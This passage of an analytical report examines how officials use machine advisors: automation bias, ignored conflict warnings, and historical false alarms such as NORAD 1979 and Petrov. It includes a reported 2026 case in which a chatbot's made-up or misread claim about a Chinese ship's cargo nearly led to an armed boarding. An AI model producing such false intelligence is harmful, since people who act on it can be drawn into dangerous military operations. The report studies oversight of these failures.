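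One possible reason is that people can multiply numbers. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are give a 52% chance of success, which is much less encouraging than "likely" followed by "very likely". But the numbers may also have described a riskier mission than the words did. The researchers translated "unlikely", their term for the chance of harming civilians, as 35%, while people in an earlier survey they cite typically took the word to mean about 16%. Participants saw a scale showing the order of the terms, however, which may have reduced the difference.

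The effect was also inconsistent. In the other group of 208 officials, who read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces, numbers made no significant difference on average. Support fell clearly only in the same version of the hostage scenario, by 0.92 points. The results are evidence against the fear that numbers make officials reckless, but they don't show that numbers reliably make them cautious. The estimates also came from human analysts, and officials might react differently to the same estimates from a machine.

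The officials had more trouble producing numerical estimates than reading them. When the 208 officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, those who used percentages gave extreme estimates more often, and their Brier scores were 14% worse than those of officials who chose from seven phrases. Other ways of scoring the phrases gave gaps of 6% to 11%, and the better-performing half of the officials showed no significant gap.

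Friedman (2025) followed this up in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* with 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 estimates. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

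An overconfident reviewer will reject too much good advice. If officials were just as overconfident when judging a machine, someone who overrode it only when 90% sure it was wrong would be mistaken in more than four overrides out of ten. The share of mistaken overrides would probably be higher for a machine that was seldom wrong, because there would be fewer errors to find.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others how likely the reverse was. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. People tend to believe the statement put in front of them. An official asked how likely a warning is to be right may therefore judge it more reliable than another official asked how likely it is to be a false alarm.

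Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better). Even the trained group would have done better by always answering 50%, and they took the test immediately after reading, so the benefit may not last. Both groups were giving quick answers to a survey. The Canadian intelligence reports that Mandel and Barnes scored were, if anything, underconfident, so careful drafting and review may correct much of the overconfidence when there is time for them.

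### Rank, fatigue and repeated use

The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks, half of them finished within 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. Real stakes might make people check advice more carefully, or fear might narrow their attention and make a ready answer more attractive. Fatigue probably makes checking worse, but none of these experiments tested officers after a night without sleep.

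Participants also answered alone. In a command post, a captain who doubts the machine may have to contradict a general who trusts it. Kahn and colleagues point out that personnel could be under standing orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Officers would then pass on its errors even if they had no automation bias, and a survey of individuals would not detect the problem.

Repeated use may matter most. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, and a government would be unlikely to buy an advisor that unreliable. Research outside the military suggests that people become less watchful as machines improve. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who receives ten pieces of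 advice a week from a system that is wrong once in a thousand times will receive wrong advice about once every two years. A ten-round survey can't show whether that officer would still be checking for errors.

Rønning (2026) has registered a trial, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, that examines a small part of this question. It tests whether people who have had AI support on two cases respond differently to AI advice on a third, which is much less exposure than two years of routine work.

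Errors of omission have received even less attention. The aircraft studies couldn't measure them because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. These errors may matter more for conflict early-warning systems, which typically fail by giving no warning before a war in a peaceful country. To measure them, researchers would need to give analysts a stream of reports in which the machine sometimes misses a developing crisis, and compare how many crises the analysts notice with and without the machine.

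## What governments did with conflict warnings

A correct warning can prevent conflict only if someone with money or authority acts on it. The warning-response gap is the failure of decision-makers to act on warnings they receive, and it limits what even an excellent machine advisor can achieve.

To study the gap, researchers need to know who received a warning and what they did next. For the two best-known American programmes, the CIA's Political Instability Task Force and the US military's ICEWS, the public record mostly shows only who received warnings. Published work on them is mainly about how well they forecast. The Task Force's effect on other researchers is easier to trace. *Data analytics to support early warning and early action* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 70 studies of conflict and atrocity prediction and found that 16% used Task Force data.

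### The European Union and the German foreign ministry

Outsiders know much more about the European Union's system, which Bressan (2024) describes step by step in *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace*. Bressan dates it to 2012, two years earlier than Sweijs and Teer do. Once a year, a statistical model ranks countries outside the EU by their risk of violent conflict over the next one to four years. It relies on data such as infant mortality, corruption and past conflict, so it can't take account of a newly formed military alliance. Diplomats and intelligence staff add that kind of information.

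Directors in the EU's diplomatic service and the European Commission then receive a list of 20 countries and choose ten as priorities for prevention, weighing the EU's interests and influence as well as the risk. (The EU revised the process in 2023, and Bressan's diagram of it shows 20 priorities instead of ten.) The directors inform the member states. Specialists study each country and propose measures, and the EU's delegation there has to report on what it does.

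By this stage the model's ranking has been weighed against several human judgements. The experts who make them rarely have to state a probability, so a persuasive colleague can outweigh better evidence, and nobody can check afterwards who was more accurate. Still, the warning does reach people senior enough to set priorities, which Bressan says many other systems struggle to achieve. The weak point is money, because delegations usually receive no extra budget for prevention. They also don't have to follow the recommendations.

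Bressan also cites three cases of late spending. The EU did not adjust its crisis-prevention spending in Georgia to outside warnings before the war of 2008, and it made no serious preventive effort in Mali before the crisis of 2012 or in Burkina Faso before 2015. These cases are weak evidence about the warning system, because the crises in Georgia and Mali came before the system could have had much effect. The EU also keeps its list of priority countries secret, so outsiders can't compare its spending with its own warnings. Bressan gives the fighting in Sudan in April 2023 as an example of what a newer six-month scan can pick up, but does not say how anyone responded.

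The German foreign ministry built its own tool, PREVIEW, which produced maps, charts, dashboards and forecasts, according to *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung*, a set of slides from the ministry (Mangelsdorf, 2020). The models mainly forecast conflict deaths, and a working group of several ministries used the results. Users strongly preferred maps and wanted products that were quick and easy to grasp. A slide about presenting situations, not forecasting them, gave the main requirements as reliable delivery, speed and attention to the customer, and did not include accuracy. Readers can see at a glance from a map that one country is at higher risk than its neighbour, but they can easily miss that most high-risk countries will stay at peace.

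Mangelsdorf also warned that PREVIEW did not use causal models, so it could show the working group where people were likely to die but not which policy would prevent the deaths. PeaceLab's *Crisis Early Warning* (2021) praised the ministry for investing heavily in such analysis and urged the next government to connect it to political decisions, which suggests that the connection was still weak.

### The intelligence community's prediction market

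American intelligence agencies hardly used a prediction market whose forecasts were more accurate than those in their own reports. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) examined why in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. From 2010, staff could use a classified network to trade points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date. A price of 0.60 for a contract that pays 1 if the event happens implies a probability of about 60%.

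About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts on this market. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited it only 10 to 20 times in its lifetime. The agencies made even less use of the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasts were even more accurate. They circulated its training material, but none of the interviewees knew of anyone trying to include forecasts from such polls in a finished report.

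The market also had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, initially took responsibility for it, then handed it back to the research agency IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside the agency's research mission, and funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these projects. Sixty percent gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56% to decision-makers' lack of interest, and 48% to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. The market gave junior and senior analysts' views equal weight, and its records could show who had been wrong. One analyst had assumed that the people using it were bored and "did not have an actual job".

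Only two interviewees mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned opaque methods. The second figure may be too low, because both figures come from a question about how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, which was likely to draw answers about budgets and sponsors. When the researchers asked what information should accompany a forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted to know how the forecasters had arrived at it.

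One interviewee argued that most important choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. This is often true of the thresholds worked out earlier. A mediation mission that is worthwhile above 1% is worthwhile at either figure, and a strike that requires 80% certainty is not justified at either. The difference matters only for a measure with a threshold in between, such as an evacuation that an embassy would order at 30%. Forecasters would therefore need to know those thresholds before choosing their questions. But Bressan finds that organisations often build a data team before deciding what action its models should inform.

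Many interviewees thought a single senior official who asked for the forecasts could have changed the analysts' behaviour. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would treat such a rule as a formality. The interviewees came largely from the researchers' contacts and all knew about the tools, so they probably viewed the tools more favourably than most of their colleagues did.

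### What a better forecast would fix

Political scientists wrote about ignored warnings long before most of today's forecasting systems existed. Richard Betts argued in 1978 that, in famous intelligence failures, the leaders who used the intelligence made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collected or analysed it. In 1997 Alexander George and Jane Holl added that leaders may deliberately ignore a good warning because taking it seriously would force a decision they would rather avoid.

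*Warning about War*, by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, puts more of the responsibility on the person giving the warning and treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. According to Bressan's summary of this research, people who warn must be credible and must allow for the constraints and trade-offs decision-makers face.

After a war, leaders are easy to blame for ignoring a warning, because investigators find the memo that predicted the war and seldom look for the memos that predicted wars elsewhere that never came. In the earlier example with 31 warnings a year, an official who ignored every one would have been right nearly 30 times. That official may have been careless, or may have learned from experience that such warnings are usually wrong.

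Better forecasts would remove some causes of the gap. Fewer false alarms would give officials more reason to pay attention. Mueller and Rauh crudely describe current practice as expecting civil war only where there already is one, which keeps false alarms low but means giving up on preventing new wars. More precise forecasts would also help, because a ministry can do little with a warning that a country will be unstable at some point in the next four years. The EU's researchers have therefore worked on a second model that forecasts up to six months ahead for regions within countries. They chose administrative regions over grid cells because diplomats find them easier to use.

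Monnier, Benett and colleagues write in *Warning Without Response*, published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, that organisations often activate their warning systems when a crisis is already imminent. They add that a system can detect early violence without explaining its causes, which leaves officials unsure what to do. A more accurate forecast would not solve that problem. In *The Future of Conflict Early Warning*, Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues (2025) report that participants at an EU workshop called for a structured database of past interventions so that researchers could study which policies work.

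A government may fail to act even on a perfect forecast because it has no interest in the country at risk, is friendly with the side preparing to attack, or is already spending its money and its ministers' time on another war. According to Bressan, most of the money that the EU and its members label as prevention goes to managing acute crises. Participants at a meeting held with the German foreign ministry asked whether early warning was still feasible in a time of "perpetual crises" (Center for Crisis Early Warning, *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning*, 2025).

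Muggah and Whitlock (2022), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Conflict Early Warning*, attribute the gap between warning and action mainly to a lack of political will. Monnier and colleagues likewise blame an aversion to action rather than weak evidence. That seems too strong for countries with no recent violence, where the evidence is weak and most warnings are false. It is more convincing for countries that have just come out of a war, where the risk of renewed violence is high and well known. The prediction market also offers some support, because its forecasts were good but little used. However, nearly half the interviewees thought that people didn't know how good the forecasts were.

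Humanitarian agencies have partly solved this problem for floods and storms by agreeing with donors in advance that a forecast above a certain level will release a fixed sum for specific measures. Nobody then has to raise money or build political support after the warning arrives. Bressan proposes adapting this to conflict. It would suit cheap steps such as sending mediators, for which false alarms do little damage. But a government that wanted the money, or wanted to keep mediators out, could try to influence the data. Automatic release also moves part of the decision from officials to the model.

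Published research offers little help in judging which of these remedies work. Khan and colleagues started with 3,475 search results and included 70 studies, none of which documented a resulting change in policy or programmes. But they included only peer-reviewed articles in English. Researchers tend to publish a model before anyone has had time to use it, and a ministry that acted on a forecast would record this in an internal memo. The finding shows that academics rarely document the use of their models. It is much weaker evidence that nobody used them, though Khan and colleagues come close to concluding this.

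### Cheap prevention and wars that never happen

Advocates of early action reply that prevention costs little enough to justify acting on many false alarms. In IMF simulations by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, each dollar spent on prevention in countries without recent violence returned at least $26 on average. That average should already include money spent on countries that would have stayed at peace anyway, because the simulated policies reached them too.

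The researchers' estimate of a $26 return per dollar spent assumes that a prevention policy is 10% effective. If returns fall in proportion to effectiveness, a policy that was only about 0.4% effective would still break even.

One reason governments don't spend more on prevention is that most of the benefit usually goes to the country that avoids the war and to its neighbours, rather than to the donor. If a donor government pays the whole cost and the return is $26 per dollar, it breaks even only if about 4% of the benefit comes back to its own country, perhaps as lower spending on refugees or emergency aid. A finance minister who expects less than that can reject the proposal without disputing the IMF's figures.

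Another reason is that nobody can observe a war that was prevented. Bressan notes that when a crisis does not come, few people believe it was imminent or that prevention made the difference. Their doubt is often justified. If a warning means a 4% risk, peace follows 96% of the time without any help, so one peaceful year is almost no evidence that mediators helped.

Even a careful experiment would struggle to show whether responding to warnings reduces the risk. Suppose officials respond to a random half of all warnings, and their response cuts the risk from 4% to 3.6%. They would need roughly 36,000 warnings in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 31 warnings a year, that would take more than 2,000 years. If the response halved the risk, it would take about 73 years. An experiment in countries at higher risk would take much less time. If a policy halved a 30% risk,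 about 120 cases in each group would be enough.

Participants at the EU workshop wanted researchers to document cases in which an early warning led to successful action. Such cases may persuade a minister, but successes alone can't show that prevention works. Uppsala University's *Agenda, Monday 15 June (Stockholm)*, the programme for a June 2026 conference, describes a better approach for mass atrocities. Researchers would use risk data to find countries where atrocities were likely but did not occur, then study why.

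The same programme credits atrocity-warning data with "97% accuracy". Khan and colleagues cite an estimate that mass killings occur in one or two countries a year. If that estimate refers to new mass killings, forecasting none in any country would be more than 97% accurate, and an official who noticed this might trust the data less.

### Closures in 2025 and 2026

Several offices that might have acted on warnings have closed. Inman reports in *Cuts to terrorism prevention departments could leave Americans exposed* that the US State Department shut its Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations on 11 July 2025. The dismantling had begun in February with the staff of the conflict-prevention bureau at USAID, the American aid agency. Under a 2019 law, the United States had planned to spend $1.5 billion over five years on prevention in places such as Libya, Mozambique and coastal West Africa,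 according to Defense One (2025).

Germany dissolved the foreign ministry department responsible for crisis prevention, stabilisation and humanitarian aid. FriEnt's *Die Strukturreform des Auswärtigen Amts* summarises an article in which Bressan credits that department with making Germany the largest international donor for conflict prevention. Foreign minister Wadephul (2026) wrote to staff in March 2026 that the new structure would combine stabilisation with work on the international order and save staff costs. *Germany overhauls foreign office amid major humanitarian budget cuts* (Chase-Lubitz, 2025) reported that Germany's humanitarian budget had fallen by 53% from 2024 to 2025 and was to stay at about the 2025 level in 2026.

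PREVIEW's place in the ministry is unclear. The Auswärtiges Amt's organisation chart of August 2026 includes an AI and data laboratory and a data-analysis desk for current conflicts, but no unit with crisis early warning in its name. Two months earlier, the Stockholm conference had listed a ministry official as desk officer for crisis early warning, so the work was evidently still going on then.

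Forecasters also lost US government funding. DevLab's *Forecasts* reports that a research group at the University of Pennsylvania lost its funding in February 2025, when the government cancelled a Defense Department research programme and dismantled USAID. The group forecast changes in civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise and protest, and produced its last forecast in November 2024. Feinstein International Center's *What the FEWS NET closure means for famine prevention* describes the closure of FEWS NET, a famine-warning network that USAID had funded for nearly 40 years. FEWS NET later relaunched its website and resumed analysis. Neither system forecast war, but analysts could use both to judge whether a country was becoming less stable. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Political Instability Task Force suffered similar cuts, because the CIA manages it.

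New warning systems are still appearing. At the Stockholm conference, the UN Development Programme launched a risk-data platform and INFORM Warning, a system for ranking future crises. But because there are fewer offices and less money to respond, even accurate new systems may widen the gap between warning and action. NYU CIC's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, a September 2026 report on the conference, still examines whether the field is closing that gap, and what trust, accountability and political will that would take.

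### Would officials listen to a language model?

A language model could help with some of these obstacles, which come from the way forecasters present their results. At the EU workshop, speakers said that many desk officers lacked the skills to interpret data. Officials who saw a forecast also wanted to know who was fighting, where, and how many people it affected. A language model can answer such questions immediately in plain prose. It can also outline the reasoning behind a probability. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought that intelligence users needed this reasoning and that the prediction market did not provide it.

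Developers are already building such tools. The UN platform launched in Stockholm has a chatbot, and GINA, a project of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, is developing one for data on relations between states. The program turns an official's question into a database search, retrieves the matching records, and has a language model write an answer from them. This keeps the answer closer to the data than if the model relied on its memory. Errors can still occur when the program turns the question into a search. Workshop participants reported trouble with ambiguous place names. "Niger", for example, is a country, a river and a state in Nigeria.

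A good explanation can also go beyond what the forecast supports. If an official asks why a country's risk has risen, a language model will readily give a cause, even when the forecast comes from a model that does not identify causes, such as PREVIEW's. The official might then fund a programme to address something that did not contribute to the risk.

In Bressan's view, a strength of the EU's yearly ranking is that it draws attention to countries the headlines leave out. A chatbot that waits for questions would lack this advantage, because officials mostly ask about countries already in the news. Developers could have it send unprompted alerts, but busy officials may ignore those as they ignored earlier warnings. Anyone can also score a published ranking later, whereas a ministry would have to save and compare thousands of private conversations to learn what its chatbot had forecast.

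We have little evidence yet on whether language models change what governments do. In a survey for the March 2025 workshop, most of the policymakers who responded used quantitative data regularly, but few used AI tools. Use has probably grown since then, but officials may read more forecasts without acting on them. A ministry could test whether chatbots affect decisions by giving half its desk officers a chatbot and the other half a dashboard with the same forecasts, then comparing what each group proposed and what the ministry funded. If the chatbot group asked for more preventive missions and the ministry approved no more than before, the remaining obstacle would be money or political will.

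## Real crises in which machine output was wrong

Governments have often ignored good warnings, but they have also begun to act on false machine output. The five best-documented cases run from 1979 to 2026. None led to a war, and the errors were discovered in quite different ways.

### RYaN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike and ordered them to look for evidence. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Much of it consisted of people watching buildings. KGB officers in London, for example, had to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night. They also had to report any rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors aren't paid.

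The programme also had a computer model. The main public source on it is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a report that the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board finished in February 1990. The US government released it in 2015 with some passages blacked out. According to the board, the model used about 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength. It rated Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. The KGB considered 60 adequate and 70 comfortable. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

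The score measured relative strength, and the KGB assumed that weakness meant an attack was coming. If Soviet power had stayed constant while American power grew by 3% a year, the score would have dropped from 60 to 45 in just under ten years, even if no one in Washington was planning an attack. The KGB also could not check the model against past nuclear first strikes, because there had been none.

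Historians disagree about how far Soviet leaders believed any of this. The board thought their fear was genuine. It noted that Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert in November 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It also criticised American intelligence estimates from 1984 for playing down the Soviet alarm. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, likewise described a leadership that feared a surprise attack.

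The historian Simon Miles argued the opposite in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), concluding from Eastern European archives that RYaN was still being set up in 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack. East German files published by the Wilson Center fit this account. In August 1984 the KGB was still discussing how to organise the work with the Stasi, the East German security service. The KGB's catalogue of 292 indicators dates from that November, a year after Able Archer.

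There is better evidence that the leaders were afraid than that the computer frightened them. Andropov was already convinced when he ordered the search, so the model may mostly have quantified a fear its users already had. No known Politburo record shows that a falling score changed a decision, and the board's account of the thresholds is hard to check while parts of it remain secret.

Nothing inside the programme exposed the error. Gordievsky wrote that KGB officers abroad often did not believe an attack was coming, but Moscow required them to report alarming signs anyway, and their reports then seemed to confirm the danger. Soviet officials had years to notice this, far longer than anyone had during the false alarms of the same period.

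### Three false alarms of missile attack

On the morning of 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, took in data from a test simulation and reported a large Soviet missile attack. The warning appeared on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and its backup site. Duty officers called a conference to assess the threat. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers then checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. The alarm had lasted about six minutes.

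All four command posts showed the same attack because they were displaying output from the same computers, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The test data had never passed through the satellites and radars, so those sensors could be used to check whether the attack was real.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a failed computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD's system continually tested the lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines and then, 18 seconds later, many more. The command had bomber crews start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. But when Strategic Air Command officers telephoned NORAD, they learned that the sensors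 had detected nothing. The screens also showed conflicting information, and the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense for a real attack.

Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, describes in his memoir how one such alarm nearly reached the president. A call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, with a report of 250 Soviet missiles, and a second call soon corrected the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The hour suggests that this was the June alarm, since the November one came mid-morning. Brzezinski believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

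Three days later the same fault produced another false alarm while engineers were trying to find it.

The Soviet case happened just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites were designed to detect the heat of American missiles against the dark background of space, but that night they picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. The computers reported one missile launch and then four more, and rated the detection as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell higher command what the warning meant.

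Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he did not yet trust the new satellite system. Ground radars could not check the warning in time, because missiles launched from America would take several more minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was false were about even. The radars never detected any missiles, which confirmed that it was.

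A calculation with invented numbers shows why Petrov could have been much more confident that the alarm was false. Suppose the satellites gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, the chance that an alarm was real would be only about 1%. If only one attack in ten would begin with so few missiles, that chance falls to 0.1%. But the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real small attack aimed at the Soviet command posts.

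The evidence does not show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often credit him with doing so. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have waited for radar confirmation of a satellite warning before launching. Much of the detail about the incident comes from Petrov's recollections years later.

### The Chinese ship

Only one of these cases involved a language model. It became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The account comes from four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Other outlets mainly retold it, so the number of articles about it is not further evidence that it is true.

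In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or one built for the government. The distinction may not matter much, because a former senior official quoted in Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026) described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

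According to the chatbot, the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. One source called the resulting intelligence report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so the cause of the error is unclear. The chatbot may have made up a cargo that appeared nowhere in the data, in which case anyone who checked its answer against the manifest would have caught the mistake. Or it may have misread a real entry, such as a pump or an alloy with both civilian and nuclear uses, which only a specialist might have noticed. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, the usual term for an answer that a language model makes up, while the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst.

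The analyst did not detect the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's sources described armed personnel preparing to board, and the other two described military aircraft already in the air.

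Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, learned that a chatbot had produced the finding, and called it off. The Jerusalem Post credits this discovery to an analyst at the command, while Ynet and Schuler credit officials and describe the analyst only as the person who used the chatbot. None of these accounts explains what prompted the closer look. If officers always trace the source of a report before boarding a foreign ship, a routine safeguard worked, though late. But the discovery may have depended on somebody happening to find the report odd, in which case a similar error might be missed next time.

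The accounts also don't give the number of hours the officials had. But they had more time than Brzezinski or Petrov, because a cargo ship moves slowly and a navy can follow it for days. Much of the time pressure probably came from the military's own schedule, unless the ship was about to enter a port where the cargo would be out of reach.

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is a judgement about what China would have done, and an earlier case gives some reason for caution. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none. The incident caused a bitter diplomatic dispute but did not lead to war. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been much more dangerous,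 especially if the crew had resisted. The case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without a chatbot, and that a government can check a suspicious cargo without boarding the ship by force.

The US government has neither confirmed nor denied the 2026 account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

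The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets. In Schuler's summary, different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Congress could check the claim about guidelines fairly easily, but the claim about earlier errors is much vaguer because the retellings give no dates, places or number of cases.

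Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have called for inspectors general to investigate the aborted boarding and an American strike in Minab, Iran, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). An AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data for the strike. IANS notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure.

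If the Minab reports are right, old data caused that error, not a language model's tendency to invent things. To catch it, a person would have had to compare the machine's map with recent images or records. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a similar lapse, in which the military missed a note saying that one of the targets was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first big AI project, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. A rule that a trained person must check every target is of little use if the military has too few trained people to check thousands of targets.

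### What stopped each error

| Case | The error | What exposed it | Time until someone caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RYaN, 1980s | Treated Soviet weakness as a sign of attack | Nothing inside the programme | Years, without a correction |
| November 1979 | Displayed a simulated attack as real | Raw data from satellites and radars | About six minutes |
| June 1980 | Changed zeros to twos in test messages | A call to NORAD, whose sensors showed no launches | Minutes |
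| September 1983 | Took sunlight on clouds for missile launches | A sceptical officer, later confirmed by radar | Minutes |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Misidentified a cargo | A check of the report's source | Unknown, but before the boarding |

Independent sensors were the most dependable check. The officers on duty in 1979 and 1980 could look at instruments that the fault had not affected, so they did not need unusual courage or insight. This check works for physical events such as a missile launch, but no instrument could have measured whether Washington intended to attack in 1983, so RYaN's users had no such check. A foreign ministry that asks a language model what a rival wants is in the same position.

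The most direct independent check on the ship was to open its containers, but that was also the dangerous step the report was supposed to justify. Officials could have tried safer checks, such as asking the port where the ship had loaded or having a specialist read the manifest. Asking a second chatbot the same question would have added less, because both could misread the same entry.

Scepticism is a less expensive safeguard than a satellite, but it depends on who is on duty. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he later said that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on. The experiments on automation bias give no strong reason to expect that most officers would do what Petrov did. The KGB's officers abroad were also sceptical, but this made no difference because they had orders about what to report.

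Checking the source stopped the boarding, but only after the answer had passed through an analyst, a second use of AI, a standard report and a chain of command. Apparently, nothing in the format showed readers that the central claim came from a chatbot. In 1980 the faulty output looked wrong because the missile counts varied erratically from screen to screen. A language model's errors usually come in the same orderly prose as its correct answers, so readers have less warning.

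The older faults were also easier to repair. Engineers replaced the chip and added checks to detect corrupted messages, and NORAD moved its testing to a separate site after the 1979 alarm. A chatbot's mistake about a ship's manifest may not come from any single component. Its makers can reduce the error rate, but the next mistake could be about a different ship or the wording of an ultimatum.

In several of these cases, forces had already begun to move when the error was discovered. A rival can see some of these movements, so even a step that is easy to reverse, such as starting bomber engines, carries some risk. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain about the danger of such mistakes. If Soviet commanders had responded to the American alert by raising their own alert level, the Americans would have had a real warning sign in addition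 to the false one.

### The cases nobody hears about

These five cases cannot show how often machine advisors are wrong, because correct warnings seldom make news and governments may keep them secret to protect their sources. The missile-warning network is a rare exception for which a rough total of alerts is public. Besides the 78 conferences in 1979, Hart and Goldwater counted 69 in the first half of 1980, so the two famous American alarms were among 147 occasions when officers had to assess a possible threat. No similar count exists for intelligence reports written with AI, so it is unknown whether one in 20 is false or one in 20,000.

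Undetected errors bias the sample the other way. If the boarding had gone ahead and found ordinary cargo, the boarding party would have known that the report was wrong. But if an aircraft bombs a warehouse that a chatbot has wrongly identified as a weapons store, nobody may search the rubble. When a machine fails to flag a real weapons shipment, there is even less evidence of the error, because there is no report to investigate.

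The sample also favours errors that people caught in time. An error that started a war would be harder to identify, because the records would be confused and officials would have strong reasons to blame the enemy. The peaceful outcome of all five cases is therefore not very reassuring.

Even near misses can stay hidden for years. The public learned of Petrov's alarm only in the 1990s, and the board's report on the war scare stayed secret for 25 years. The ship story came out within months because four people talked to reporters. The senators have asked the inspectors general to find out whether AI-enabled targeting had other significant failures that the government never disclosed. An answer would make the record of failures more complete, but the investigators would also have to count the correct reports to calculate an error rate.

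## Rules and designs for overseeing machine advisors

In all five cases a person made the final decision, so requiring a human decision would not have prevented any of the errors. Yet most current rules on military AI require a human decision and barely address the advice that comes before it.

### What binds governments now

The main text in American law is section 1638 of the annual defence policy act, the National Defense Authorization Act, for fiscal year 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Under its policy, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. The policy also protects the working of the weapons and the validation of orders, but it doesn't cover the advice a president hears before deciding. The section supports using AI in early-warning networks and planning,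 provided that it doesn't make critical systems easier to compromise.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that AI strengthens human decision-making. The text is weaker than that, since it is a statement of policy with no penalty, no required test and no procedure for telling a president which system produced a warning.

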